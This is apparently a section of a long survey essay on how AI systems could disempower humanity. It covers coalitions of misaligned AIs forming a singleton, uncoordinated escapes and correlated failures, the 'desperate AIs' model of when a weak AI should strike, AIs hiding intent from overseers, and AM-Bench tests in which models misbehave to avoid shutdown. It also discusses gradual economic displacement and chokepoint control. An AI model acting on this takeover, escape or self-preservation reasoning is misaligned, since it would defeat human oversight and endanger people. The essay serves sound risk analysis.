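Strictly speaking, this coalition was not enough to disempower humanity, though it did take three quarters of humanity's possible future. This outcome resembles Bales's borderline case, in which Earth flourishes while AIs run the galaxy, except that here some humans also keep a large part of space.

The scenario's author considers it just as plausible that the deal would fall through, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. The author also thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had not been about to overtake them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic.

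By contrast, delay favors the AIs in Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023), a set of sketches that draws on conversations with Kokotajlo and others. "CCF" stands for the compute-centric framework, a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI improves quickly but without a sudden leap. In the sketches, people give millions of AIs control of more and more of the economy, and perhaps of the armed forces, because they fear falling behind their rivals. At first humans could do enough damage that the AIs would not find a fight worthwhile. Later humans can't, and the AIs, which had no reason to hurry, can decide the outcome among themselves.

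Alexander expects the factions to form along company lines. Between three and ten companies might each have a flagship model, and all the copies of one model would share its values and act almost as one. The factions would make deals much as countries make treaties, and billions of quarrelling humans would be at a disadvantage in those deals. Humans might do better if the copies had more varied values, because many small factions would have more need for common laws that protected everyone. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AIs would keep something like the present legal order and that people would live safely under it.

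The two accounts differ mainly in whether a leading AI stays loyal. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 is loyal and improving quickly, so delay hurts the conspirators. If all the leading AIs are misaligned, they can wait until a 10 per cent chance of success has become much higher.

### When a pact becomes a singleton

Several AIs bound by one agreement might together form the single ruler that the rival account predicts. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one agent. Such an agreement would meet Bostrom's definition only if it were secure enough and controlled enough of the world.

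| Arrangement | Can it defeat every threat to itself? | Does it control the main features of the world? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 and Deep-1 work together inside a Chinese company | No, people can still shut them down | No | No |
| AIs agree to keep humans out of power and compete over everything else | No, one member may outgrow the rest | No | No |
| Inspectors enforce the treaty of early 2028 | No, it could collapse at any time | Only some, such as AI training | No |
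| Consensus-1 limits AI development and enforces the division of space | Yes, if it works as designed | Yes | Yes |

Consensus-1 counts as a singleton even though the AIs that designed it keep their own goals, because a singleton can contain many independent agents. A pact might also qualify without a central enforcer. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough agents adopted the code and could detect violations, the remaining agents would benefit from adopting it too. He would count the result as a singleton if the code was detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by world society as a whole. An agreement that did nothing more than exclude humans would not meet that condition.

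Part of the disagreement between the two accounts is therefore about wording. Someone who expects "one AI in control" and someone who expects "a coalition of AIs" may both be picturing Consensus-1, or something like it, governing the world. The order of events still matters, because *A Common Sense Case* assumes that the AIs could not build their shared successor while humans were around to stop them. They would first have to get rid of humanity together, with no higher power yet enforcing their agreement. In that case, a singleton would result from human disempowerment, so it could not have been needed to cause it.

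### What the two sides still disagree about

Calling the coalition a singleton leaves open how many AIs have to be misaligned. If one AI can overpower everyone, the outcome depends only on its goals. A coalition needs enough misaligned members to overcome both humans and the AIs that remain loyal to them. *The Polarity Problem* compares two worlds. The first has one superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The second has many superintelligences, of which 10 per cent are aligned. The paper judges people's chances to be better in the second world, where they are sure to have some advocates, and suggests that they may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is on their side. How large that mass must be depends on how much the loyal AIs can do, and the misaligned ones may have advantages in a fight because they need not obey laws or avoid harm.

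The coalition must also hold together long enough to succeed. While people still have power, they can offer its members a better deal for leaving. Alexander describes an amnesty in which a misaligned AI that turned itself in would get some of what it wanted, such as its own data centre with free electricity. An AI that could take over alone would have no use for this offer, but a junior partner in a risky conspiracy might accept it if it believed that people would keep their promise. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break the promise.

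Building a joint successor creates another chance for betrayal, because each AI could try to slip in its own values at the expense of the others', so the AIs would face their own alignment problem. In the 2026 scenario, they are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour the division of space. The scenario's author tried an ending without such an enforcer and ran into problems, but doesn't know whether this reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination. If AIs can't reliably commit to agreements with each other, a coalition may break up before it wins, or its members may turn on each other afterwards, which would do little for humans who had already lost power.

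Yudkowsky thinks humans would get no share, because they can't take part in the bargaining. In the scenario, Elara-3 bargains for them, backed by the computing power of the United States. People without such a representative do much worse. The Chinese leadership signs the treaty on Deep-2's advice, learns nothing about the division of space, and later loses power to a world government led by the United States. Even the Americans have to rely on an AI's word that the deal is sound and that Consensus-1 will keep it. The security of their quarter of space depends on Elara-3's loyalty and on how well the three AIs build the enforcer.

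## The case that several AIs acting separately are enough

AIs that conspire have to find each other, agree on terms and keep to them, and people might stop them at any of those steps. Carlsmith argues in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that humans could lose power even if the AIs never cooperate. In his example, Agent A escapes from a laboratory and spreads across server farms in one country. Later, Agent B does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that Agent A exists. If this happens often enough, and people can't contain and correct it, humans could end up with no power, even if the AIs are fighting one another.

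The danger comes from the limits of human defences. A government that could track down one escaped AI might not manage ten, because it would need the same investigators, spare computers and political attention for all of them. Meanwhile, each AI still free could gain more money, hardware and human allies. Copies of one model count as separate AIs only if each copy wants power for itself, because under Carlsmith's rule, copies that share a goal count as a single agent.

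### How long people have to respond

Many AIs acting without coordination are very unlikely to all seek power at exactly the same moment. Carlsmith therefore asks how close together the attempts would have to be. He distinguishes a "relatively short" window from a "relatively long" one but doesn't give a length for either. If Agents A and B escape a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once, but if the gap is six months, people may have regained full control before Agent B escapes.

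If scattered attempts over a long period could disempower humans, the situation would be very dangerous, because the AIs' choices would hardly need to be related. But people have a better chance of avoiding that situation, since they would have time to notice and correct each attempt.

Suppose one AI escapes every month. If people take two months to contain each one, they will be dealing with two at a time on average. If they take six months, they will be dealing with six. And if some can never be contained, perhaps because they have hidden copies all over the world, the total will keep rising even if escapes are rare. Spreading the escapes over a longer period therefore makes them easier to survive only if people can fully contain each AI.

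Several attempts within a short period are harder to rule out, because even AIs that cannot communicate could act at about the same time for separate reasons.

### An illustration with ten systems

How much this matters depends on whether the AIs' failures are related. In an invented example, ten AI systems each have a 10 per cent chance of seeking power in a harmful way during some short window, and society can handle three such failures at once but not four.

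If the failures are independent, the chance of four or more is

1 − [0.9¹⁰ + 10(0.1)(0.9⁹) + 45(0.1²)(0.9⁸) + 120(0.1³)(0.9⁷)] ≈ 1.3%.

Now suppose that all ten systems have the same hidden fault, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that something sets it off during the window. Each system is as likely to fail as before, so the expected number of failures is still one. But either all ten fail or none do, so the chance of overwhelming society is 10 per cent, nearly eight times as high as before.

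The shared fault doesn't have to account for all of the risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure, and the rest of each system's 10 per cent risk of failure is independent, the chance of four or more failures is about 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared fault.

The comparison changes if society can handle fewer failures:

| Failures society can handle at once | Chance of exceeding that if failures are independent | Chance if one shared fault causes all ten |
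|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 10% |
| One | 26% | 10% |
| Two | 7% | 10% |
| Three | 1.3% | 10% |
| Four | 0.2% | 10% |

In the top row, any one of the ten AIs could disempower humanity by itself. Ten different systems are then much worse than ten identical ones, because each is a separate chance for something to go fatally wrong. Variety protects people only if they can withstand a few failures. Someone who expects a single AI to be able to take over should therefore find little comfort in variety, while someone who thinks it would take several has good reason to want it.

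### Why different AIs might fail together

AIs may fail together because they are alike. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists shared weights, architectures, training data and training pressures as sources of related errors among AI agents. Two agents trained against the same reward model, a program that scores their answers, will both inherit its biases. The paper is about using AI to do safety research, but the same causes could produce a shared tendency to seek power.

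The simplest way for separate AIs to have the same flaw is to share weights. If a company publishes a model's weights, or thieves steal them, thousands of operators may run the same network with the same flaw. Companies can also build different products on one base model, and further training may not remove its flaws. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes it as established that agents with a common base model may fail together, and cites work that found blind spots shared by such agents.

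Companies that train their own models from scratch may still use similar methods. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how this can spread a trait that does not contribute to the reward. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely the trait correlates with reproductive success. In a small simulated example, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the trait tended to occur in the better actions. As training favoured those actions, the trait became more common, and the equation closely matched the change. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

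Several companies could therefore strengthen the same unwanted trait unintentionally if their models already showed it occasionally and their training tasks happened to favour it. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens with dangerous traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training, so that developers can find and address the causes of misaligned traits.

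One candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the task its developers intended. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that this becomes more likely as training covers a wider range of tasks. Since companies want models that can do many things, they might all run into the same problem. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate, in the open model Olmo 3, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that had found reward-seeking growing over a training run. A single failed replication can't show which differences between the models mattered, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning will push every model the same way.

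Developers can also make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that human reviewers share biases and that whole bodies of research may rest on the same assumption. If every company relied on the same test for hidden goals and it missed some, they could all release flawed systems at about the same time, even if the flaws differed.

Events might lead AIs with different makers and different goals to seek power at the same time. Carlsmith points out that a war, a natural disaster or a breakdown of social order could make attempts to grab power more likely to succeed, and so tempt many AIs at once. One AI's attempt could also provoke others, either by creating such disorder or by making other AIs fear that people would respond by tightening control over all of them, leaving no later chance. This could happen as long as each AI was already willing to seek power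 when the odds improved.

### How similar present models are

Current AI models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known by the time of the study. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The paper suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from much the same internet text, went through similar training on human feedback and have similar architectures, but it did not test these explanations separately.

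*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows what such a correlation does to safety in numbers. It had small models make rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. If *n* estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent estimates. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so buying from several suppliers would not have helped much.

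*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI "judges", which compare two answers and pick the better one, and found that pairing a leading model with an open-weight one gave more varied errors than pairing leading models from different companies. On one standard test, judges built on leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as Gemini judges had with each other. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The paper suggests that models of similar ability may share more errors, though its experiment does not identify the cause. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites similar evidence from a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

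A wrong forecast is very different from an attempt to seize power. Two models can misjudge the same election because they relied on the same news reports, without sharing any goal. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to misaligned conduct. It put ten leading models from five companies into 35 simulated office jobs, in industries such as finance and healthcare. While doing routine tasks, each model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to protect itself by misbehaving. Each model faced each situation 25 times. The models' rates of misbehavior differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Two Gemini models misbehaved the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did.

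These results make it unlikely that all leading models share one flaw that makes them misbehave together, but they don't show that the models fail independently. If one model misbehaves in 60 per cent of situations and another in 5 per cent, the second may still fail only in situations where the first does, which would make their failures closely related. An office test is also weak evidence of what more capable AIs would do if they had a real chance of gaining power. The evidence is stronger for shared errors of judgement than for shared misaligned goals, so it gives no reason to prefer the 10 per cent figure, the 1.3 per cent figure or any number in between.

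Shared errors could still weaken people's defences. If AI guards have the same blind spots as the AIs they watch, several guards may approve the same dangerous action. Gradient Institute warns that their agreement would look like successful checking. In the ten-system example, people who believed they could handle three failures at once might be able to handle only one.

### Why a weak AI might strike early

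An AI whose rivals may overtake it has reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success. Sotala calls the scenario in which many weak AIs reason this way "the wars of the desperate AIs".

Some writers turn this reasoning into a simple model. Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of defeating humanity and must then fight all the other AIs, with each of the *n* contenders equally likely to win. Its overall chance is *p*/*n*. If its chance against humans is 2 per cent and there are five contenders, including itself, its overall chance is 0.4 per cent. If in a year it would have a 10 per cent chance against humans and there would be ten contenders, its overall chance would rise to 1 per cent, so it should wait. But if it would have only a 3 per cent chance and there would be fifteen contenders, its overall chance would fall to 0.2 per cent, so it should strike now, even though it will almost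 certainly fail.

The AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early, since they fall further behind the faster ones the longer they wait. A model that its developers are about to replace is in a particularly bad position, because the new version may be more capable and have different goals. Unless the model sees its successor as a continuation of itself, it may regard being replaced as a defeat.

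The arrival of a much stronger model could also give many weaker AIs the same deadline. The incentive to strike early would then make their attempts both earlier and closer together, which is when people find them hardest to handle.

The model assumes that an AI values only total victory and will accept near-certain defeat for a tiny chance of it. An AI with more modest goals might prefer to keep working for people or to bargain with other AIs. An AI might also badly overestimate or underestimate its chances. Sotala acknowledges that an AI that turns on its makers may only be trying to gain some independence and the ability to resist stronger AIs later.

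A weak AI could still do great damage. Sotala argues that it would only need to be good enough at something like biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, not better than people at everything. How good it would need to be depends on the defences it faces. A pathogen that would devastate an unprepared world might do little harm in one with fast vaccines and good disease surveillance.

Conflicts between AIs could also kill a great many people even if none of the AIs wanted humanity gone. Each AI would have reason to attack the data centres, power stations and networks that its rivals ran on, and hospitals and water systems need electricity too. An AI might attack the engineers who maintained a rival's hardware, or persuade one country to bomb another's computers. Biological weapons would be especially dangerous, since they could kill a rival's human supporters without harming the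 AI that used them.

### Whether failed attempts would make people safer

If weak AIs attack before they are ready, most will fail, and people will learn of the danger while they can still act on it. A company might discover a model trying to copy itself, or a bank might trace a theft to an AI. Each case would give researchers evidence about what went wrong and make the risk harder for sceptics to dismiss. On this view, a world with many impatient AIs might be safer than one with a single patient AI, which could hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Carlsmith also lists catching AIs in the act as one way people might learn of the danger in time.

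The ten-system example gives this objection some support. When failures are independent, at least one occurs in 65 per cent of windows, and about 98 per cent of those windows have three or fewer, so people are very likely to survive the first failures they see. If they learn enough from those failures to halve each system's chance of failing, from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of four or more failures in the next window falls from 1.3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

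With one shared fault, nothing goes wrong in 90 per cent of windows. In the other 10 per cent, all ten systems fail at once, and people have had no small failures to learn from. Warnings are therefore most common where the danger is lowest. A long quiet period might mean that the systems are safe, or that they share a fault that nothing has triggered yet.

Even when warnings come, people may draw the wrong lesson from them. The AIs they catch will tend to be the impatient and clumsy ones. If developers respond by training models until the bad behaviour stops appearing, they might remove the tendency to seek power, or they might keep only the models that hide it better. A patient AI might even benefit from a rival's failure, if people then held back new competitors and trusted the systems that had behaved well so far.

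People also need time to act on what they learn. Engineers might fix a security hole in days, but finding out why a model tried to escape and retraining related models could take months. Several failed attempts in the same week would therefore hardly help, though they would help a great deal if they were spread over several years. This gives developers a reason to space out the release of powerful systems and to keep the means to shut them down quickly, even if they think each system is probably safe.

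### Disaster and permanent loss

Humans still run the world after Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", however great the damage. In the ten-system example, four failures are more than society can handle at once, but the loss of control need not be permanent there either. People might lose several cities or the internet for a year and then win them back, particularly if the AIs had damaged each other in the meantime.

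Humanity's loss of influence would last only if some AIs survived with enough power to stay beyond human control and humans remained too weak to change that. If each AI held its own data centres, factories and weapons, and could defend them against a much poorer humanity, people might never recover their influence, however much the AIs fought each other. This requires far more capable AIs than the desperate ones in Sotala's story, which act because they are weak and may be able to start a disaster but would be poorly placed to keep power afterwards.

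A disaster that people survive can still make permanent loss more likely. Sotala describes a condition called global turbulence, in which existing institutions are challenged and coordinating or planning ahead becomes harder. A government rebuilding after an AI-made epidemic might have fewer experts to supervise the next system and, being short of workers, more reason to rely on it. If another AI then escaped, it would face weaker defences than the first. But governments could also respond to the disaster by restricting AI far more strictly. The outcome would depend largely on how much of the state still worked and whether people agreed on what caused the disaster.

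## The case that competition can displace humans without any AI seizing power

People might also lose their influence even if no AI tries to take power, because companies and governments keep replacing them with machines that do the job better. Each replacement could make sense to whoever ordered it, and there might be no particular day on which control changed hands.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a scenario of this kind that begins with ordinary business software. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and rival companies use it to build "management assistants". The software analyzes a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that use it outcompete the others, which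 have to adopt it too or lose business.

The most automated firms also close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Together they supply raw materials, buildings, electricity and robots that can make almost anything, until the group, called the "production web", can run without outside input. One member then develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have no human workers, and their former employees have generous retirement packages.

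Regulators can't keep up with the firms. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies that auditors can barely trace. The courts can't do much, because competition law is designed to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them content.

By the time people are certain that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they rely on the firms for their basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The firms no longer have to please anyone. They keep producing, and gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

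### Why changing the steps leaves the ending alone

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep the firms as customers, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries relax these demands to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, events become uncontrollable in little more than a year. Trading programs built around a new digital currency give away houses and food, and most people are delighted.

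Critch calls what they have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the whole group still arrives.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A firm that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a slow bank loses them to a faster one. If a government shuts down one dangerous firm, others can take over its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure, to find better ways for rivals to cooperate, and to give each AI strong preferences against harming people.

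Critch applies the same idea to war. Two countries each set up an AI system to detect attacks and promise to destroy the other if the system detects one. A false alarm then starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether the system retaliates automatically or human officers follow orders to trust it, because each country relies on the same threat either way.

These stories illustrate the idea, but they can't show how strong the pressure would be in practice. A commenter who greatly admired the post objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that dismisses its staff.

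### Why institutions serve people now

Critch's story is mostly about firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It argues that institutions have served people as well as they have partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do their work and thinking, so they suffer if they treat people too badly. The paper suggests that we overlook this second reason because we have never seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

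The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone pays them to work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be few jobs left to move to.

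The early stages may look like ordinary economic change, because workers would still be losing jobs to other people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AIs acting alone.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, an ideology could flourish even while it ruined its human followers.

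Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. It also gives ordinary people a last resort, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, but even they need human police and soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines to keep order would need its citizens far less.

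Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can just move the problem. Suppose that wages disappear and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can eat, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile the companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising. A country that holds back from AI to protect its citizens' influence may also become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the strongest states could be those whose people have the least say.

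The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the *relative* kind, people may be richer than today, but they control an ever smaller part of the economy and have little say in its direction. In the *absolute* kind, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can put these to more profitable use. People might not resist relative disempowerment very hard, since they would be comfortable, and it could leave them too weak to prevent absolute disempowerment.

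### Why the owners would not stop it

If every AI faithfully served the firm owners or government leaders it worked for, it is hard to see why those people would let competition keep displacing humans.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that an aligned firm would automate as fully as any other. It would join the same network of trades, make just as much money, and spend it as its shareholders wished. If food ran short, it would work hard to feed them. By this argument, competition explains why firms produce so much, but not why their shareholders would stop benefiting.

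Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a company's board holds regular meetings with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. The boards would all prefer that everyone slowed down, but they fail to agree.

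Small errors can add up when nobody corrects them. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, and the losses compounded, only about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions. But an AI trying to serve its owners would notice the growing gap and either tell them or change course. Christiano therefore counted Critch's chief executive as a clear case of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy day to day while moving further from what the board really wants.

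They also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Critch worried that those who want only to accumulate resources would outgrow those who also spend some on human welfare. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly, and gave the example of an owner who saves 95 per cent of income in a world where the average is 99 per cent. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, then by the time the economy has grown *G* times larger, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

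*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the owner has lost less than a third of their original share and is nearly 7,000 times richer. Christiano roughly estimated a loss of half, which would still be slow. For owners to lose nearly everything, something else would have to go wrong, such as a war, the seizure of their property, or AIs that kept the money.

Critch suggested that selection for speed and simplicity would favour the parts of each company that cared least about people, and that those parts would cooperate across borders. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a few governments would have enough power to stop the process. He argued that if their AI advisers were honest, leaders would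 learn that they and everyone else were about to die, which would give them as strong a reason to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war.

Christiano has the stronger argument about the production web. In the story, the firms' true objectives are opaque products of their training, so their AIs are misaligned from the beginning. Competition matters because it leads owners to entrust a great deal to these AIs with little oversight.

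### When most people lose but some do not

Tom Davidson, whose forecast of steady AI progress underlies Alexander's takeover sketches, makes similar objections to Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the machines' owners, who by default are people. Even if AIs make all the films and write all the news, he argues, people with money will still choose what to watch and read. He adds that the leading states and AI companies are run by perhaps a few dozen people, who could ask truthful AIs where events were heading and get their help in reaching an agreement.

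Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. In the second case, someone with no job and few investments would have little influence over a government that needed neither their labour nor their taxes. If this lasted, nearly all humans would be disempowered, even though no AI had gained power at their expense.

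Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that one has to ask whom the AIs are aligned *to*. An AI built to serve a government might serve the institution rather than the person leading it. Kulveit compared such a leader to the British king, who has almost no say over the taxes officials collect in his name. Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. The comparison may therefore fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

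Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. They probably would if only a few people had to agree. Changing the goals would be harder if hundreds of legislators, judges and company executives could each block a change, as they can in many democracies.

One of the paper's co-authors described how leaders might knowingly give up control. A leader might accept great wealth and power for a hundred years in exchange for letting an AI take over afterward and do as it likes. Others might have to make similar bargains to keep up. The co-author said this would not require misalignment, because the AI would be doing what the leader agreed to. Davidson disagreed, arguing that the leader could have chosen an AI that shared human aims. The co-author worried more that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, in which case companies might not use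 aligned systems even if they knew how to build them.

Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the argument, using a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AIs that don't seek power but spend most of what they produce on things no human values. People use these AIs anyway, because anyone who doesn't falls behind their neighbours. Over time, people come to believe that the AIs deserve their share, or that the distant future doesn't matter, and they prefer AIs that agree with them. In a variation, engineers know how to make AI truthful, but companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery.

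Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. AIs would have to be accurate about anything people could check, and that habit might carry over to other subjects. Companies' own staff would also have strong reasons to want honest advice.

| Version | Does it need misaligned AI? | What do people fail to agree on? | Who has power at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The production web | Yes, the firms stop serving their shareholders | Slowing down automation | The automated firms |
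| Wages disappear, but owners keep control of their AIs | No | Sharing wealth and political influence | A small group of people |
| AIs serve institutions instead of the people who lead them | Disputed | Whom the AIs should obey | Institutions that no person really controls |
| Leaders trade away the future for present gains | Disputed | Refusing such bargains | AIs, eventually |
| A false alarm starts an automated war | Only in the sense that a warning system malfunctions | Giving up the threat of retaliation | Nobody, if everyone dies |

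### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline and almost none that slows it. In these scenarios, people look on while their society slides towards disaster. But in the past, people have fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023.

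Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs because of it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their laws and institutions differ. He argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. That upheaval might lead governments to restrict AI so severely that the predicted future never comes.

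This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. The studios also still needed the screenwriters, an advantage that people in these scenarios would lose.

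### What could make the loss permanent

A single ruler could stop humans from ever regaining power. Without one, something else would have to keep them from recovering.

Extinction would be permanent, whether it came from war or from the slow loss of farmland and water. If people survived, their dependence on the machines would make recovery hard. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't close the production web without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them to survive. People might still free themselves over several decades if they first built their own farms and power stations. They would need land, and also skills that they may have lost by then. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in training for work that they think AI will soon do.

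Competition could also discourage countries from putting humans back in charge of their economies and armies, since a country that did so might fall behind the others. But this obstacle would disappear if the main powers agreed to change together, or if one of them was far enough ahead to change without being overtaken.

People's leverage through force could last longer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes while real power passes to automated systems, and argues that the loss becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions. People have lost such rights before and won them back, but only when the state still needed its people. Automated police could remove that leverage. Many governments could then enforce the loss of power, each within its own borders, without anyone ruling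 the world.

The chance of recovery would then depend on whether the machines still obeyed anyone. If they did, the people in command could restore everyone else's influence, and the loss would be permanent only if those people and their successors never did so. If the machines obeyed nobody and were far more capable than humans, nobody could order them to restore human influence. Short of extinction, misaligned AI therefore seems necessary for *all* humans to lose their influence permanently, but not for *nearly all* of them to do so.

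Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for hope, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the same process would weaken people's ability to correct it. For example, a strike works only while an employer needs the workers, so people might have to act while most of them were still doing well.

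## The case that control of a few critical systems is enough

An AI could gain power over people much as strikers gain power over an employer, by controlling something the other side can't do without. It would only have to control a chokepoint, meaning a system that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. It could do this without running the economy or defeating every army.

### How hubs give power to whoever holds them

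*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science study of this kind of power between states, describes global finance and the internet as networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. These hubs can form without anyone planning them. A service is more useful when more people use it, so newcomers join the hubs that are already busy. This also makes the hubs hard to leave, since a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once.

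SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send payment instructions, grew in this way. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 banks everywhere depended on SWIFT, which served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries.

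Farrell and Newman describe two advantages that control of a hub can bring. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch what passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off. A state needs suitable laws and agencies to use either. The United States, for example, could make its internet companies hand over information about foreigners, but it had no institution that could order them to shut other countries out.

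The theory is about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, as a condition in which an "actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. An AI could be such an actor. It would have no laws or agencies of its own to compel the hub, so it would need other means, such as control of the software or staff who followed its instructions. A bargaining advantage is also much less than control of the future, and anyone making this argument has to explain how one could lead to the other.

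### Destroying, denying and governing

The power to *destroy* is the ability to do damage that people cannot undo. The power to *deny* is the ability to withhold something they need, with the option of restoring it. The power to *govern* is the ability to have one's decisions carried out day after day. An agent can have one of these powers without the others. For example, the crew of a nuclear submarine could destroy a city but could not govern it.

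Sanctions show that denying a country access to a critical system can fall far short of governing it. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Three years later, under pressure from these and other measures, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, but its leaders stayed in power. SWIFT also disconnected several large Russian banks in 2022, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine.

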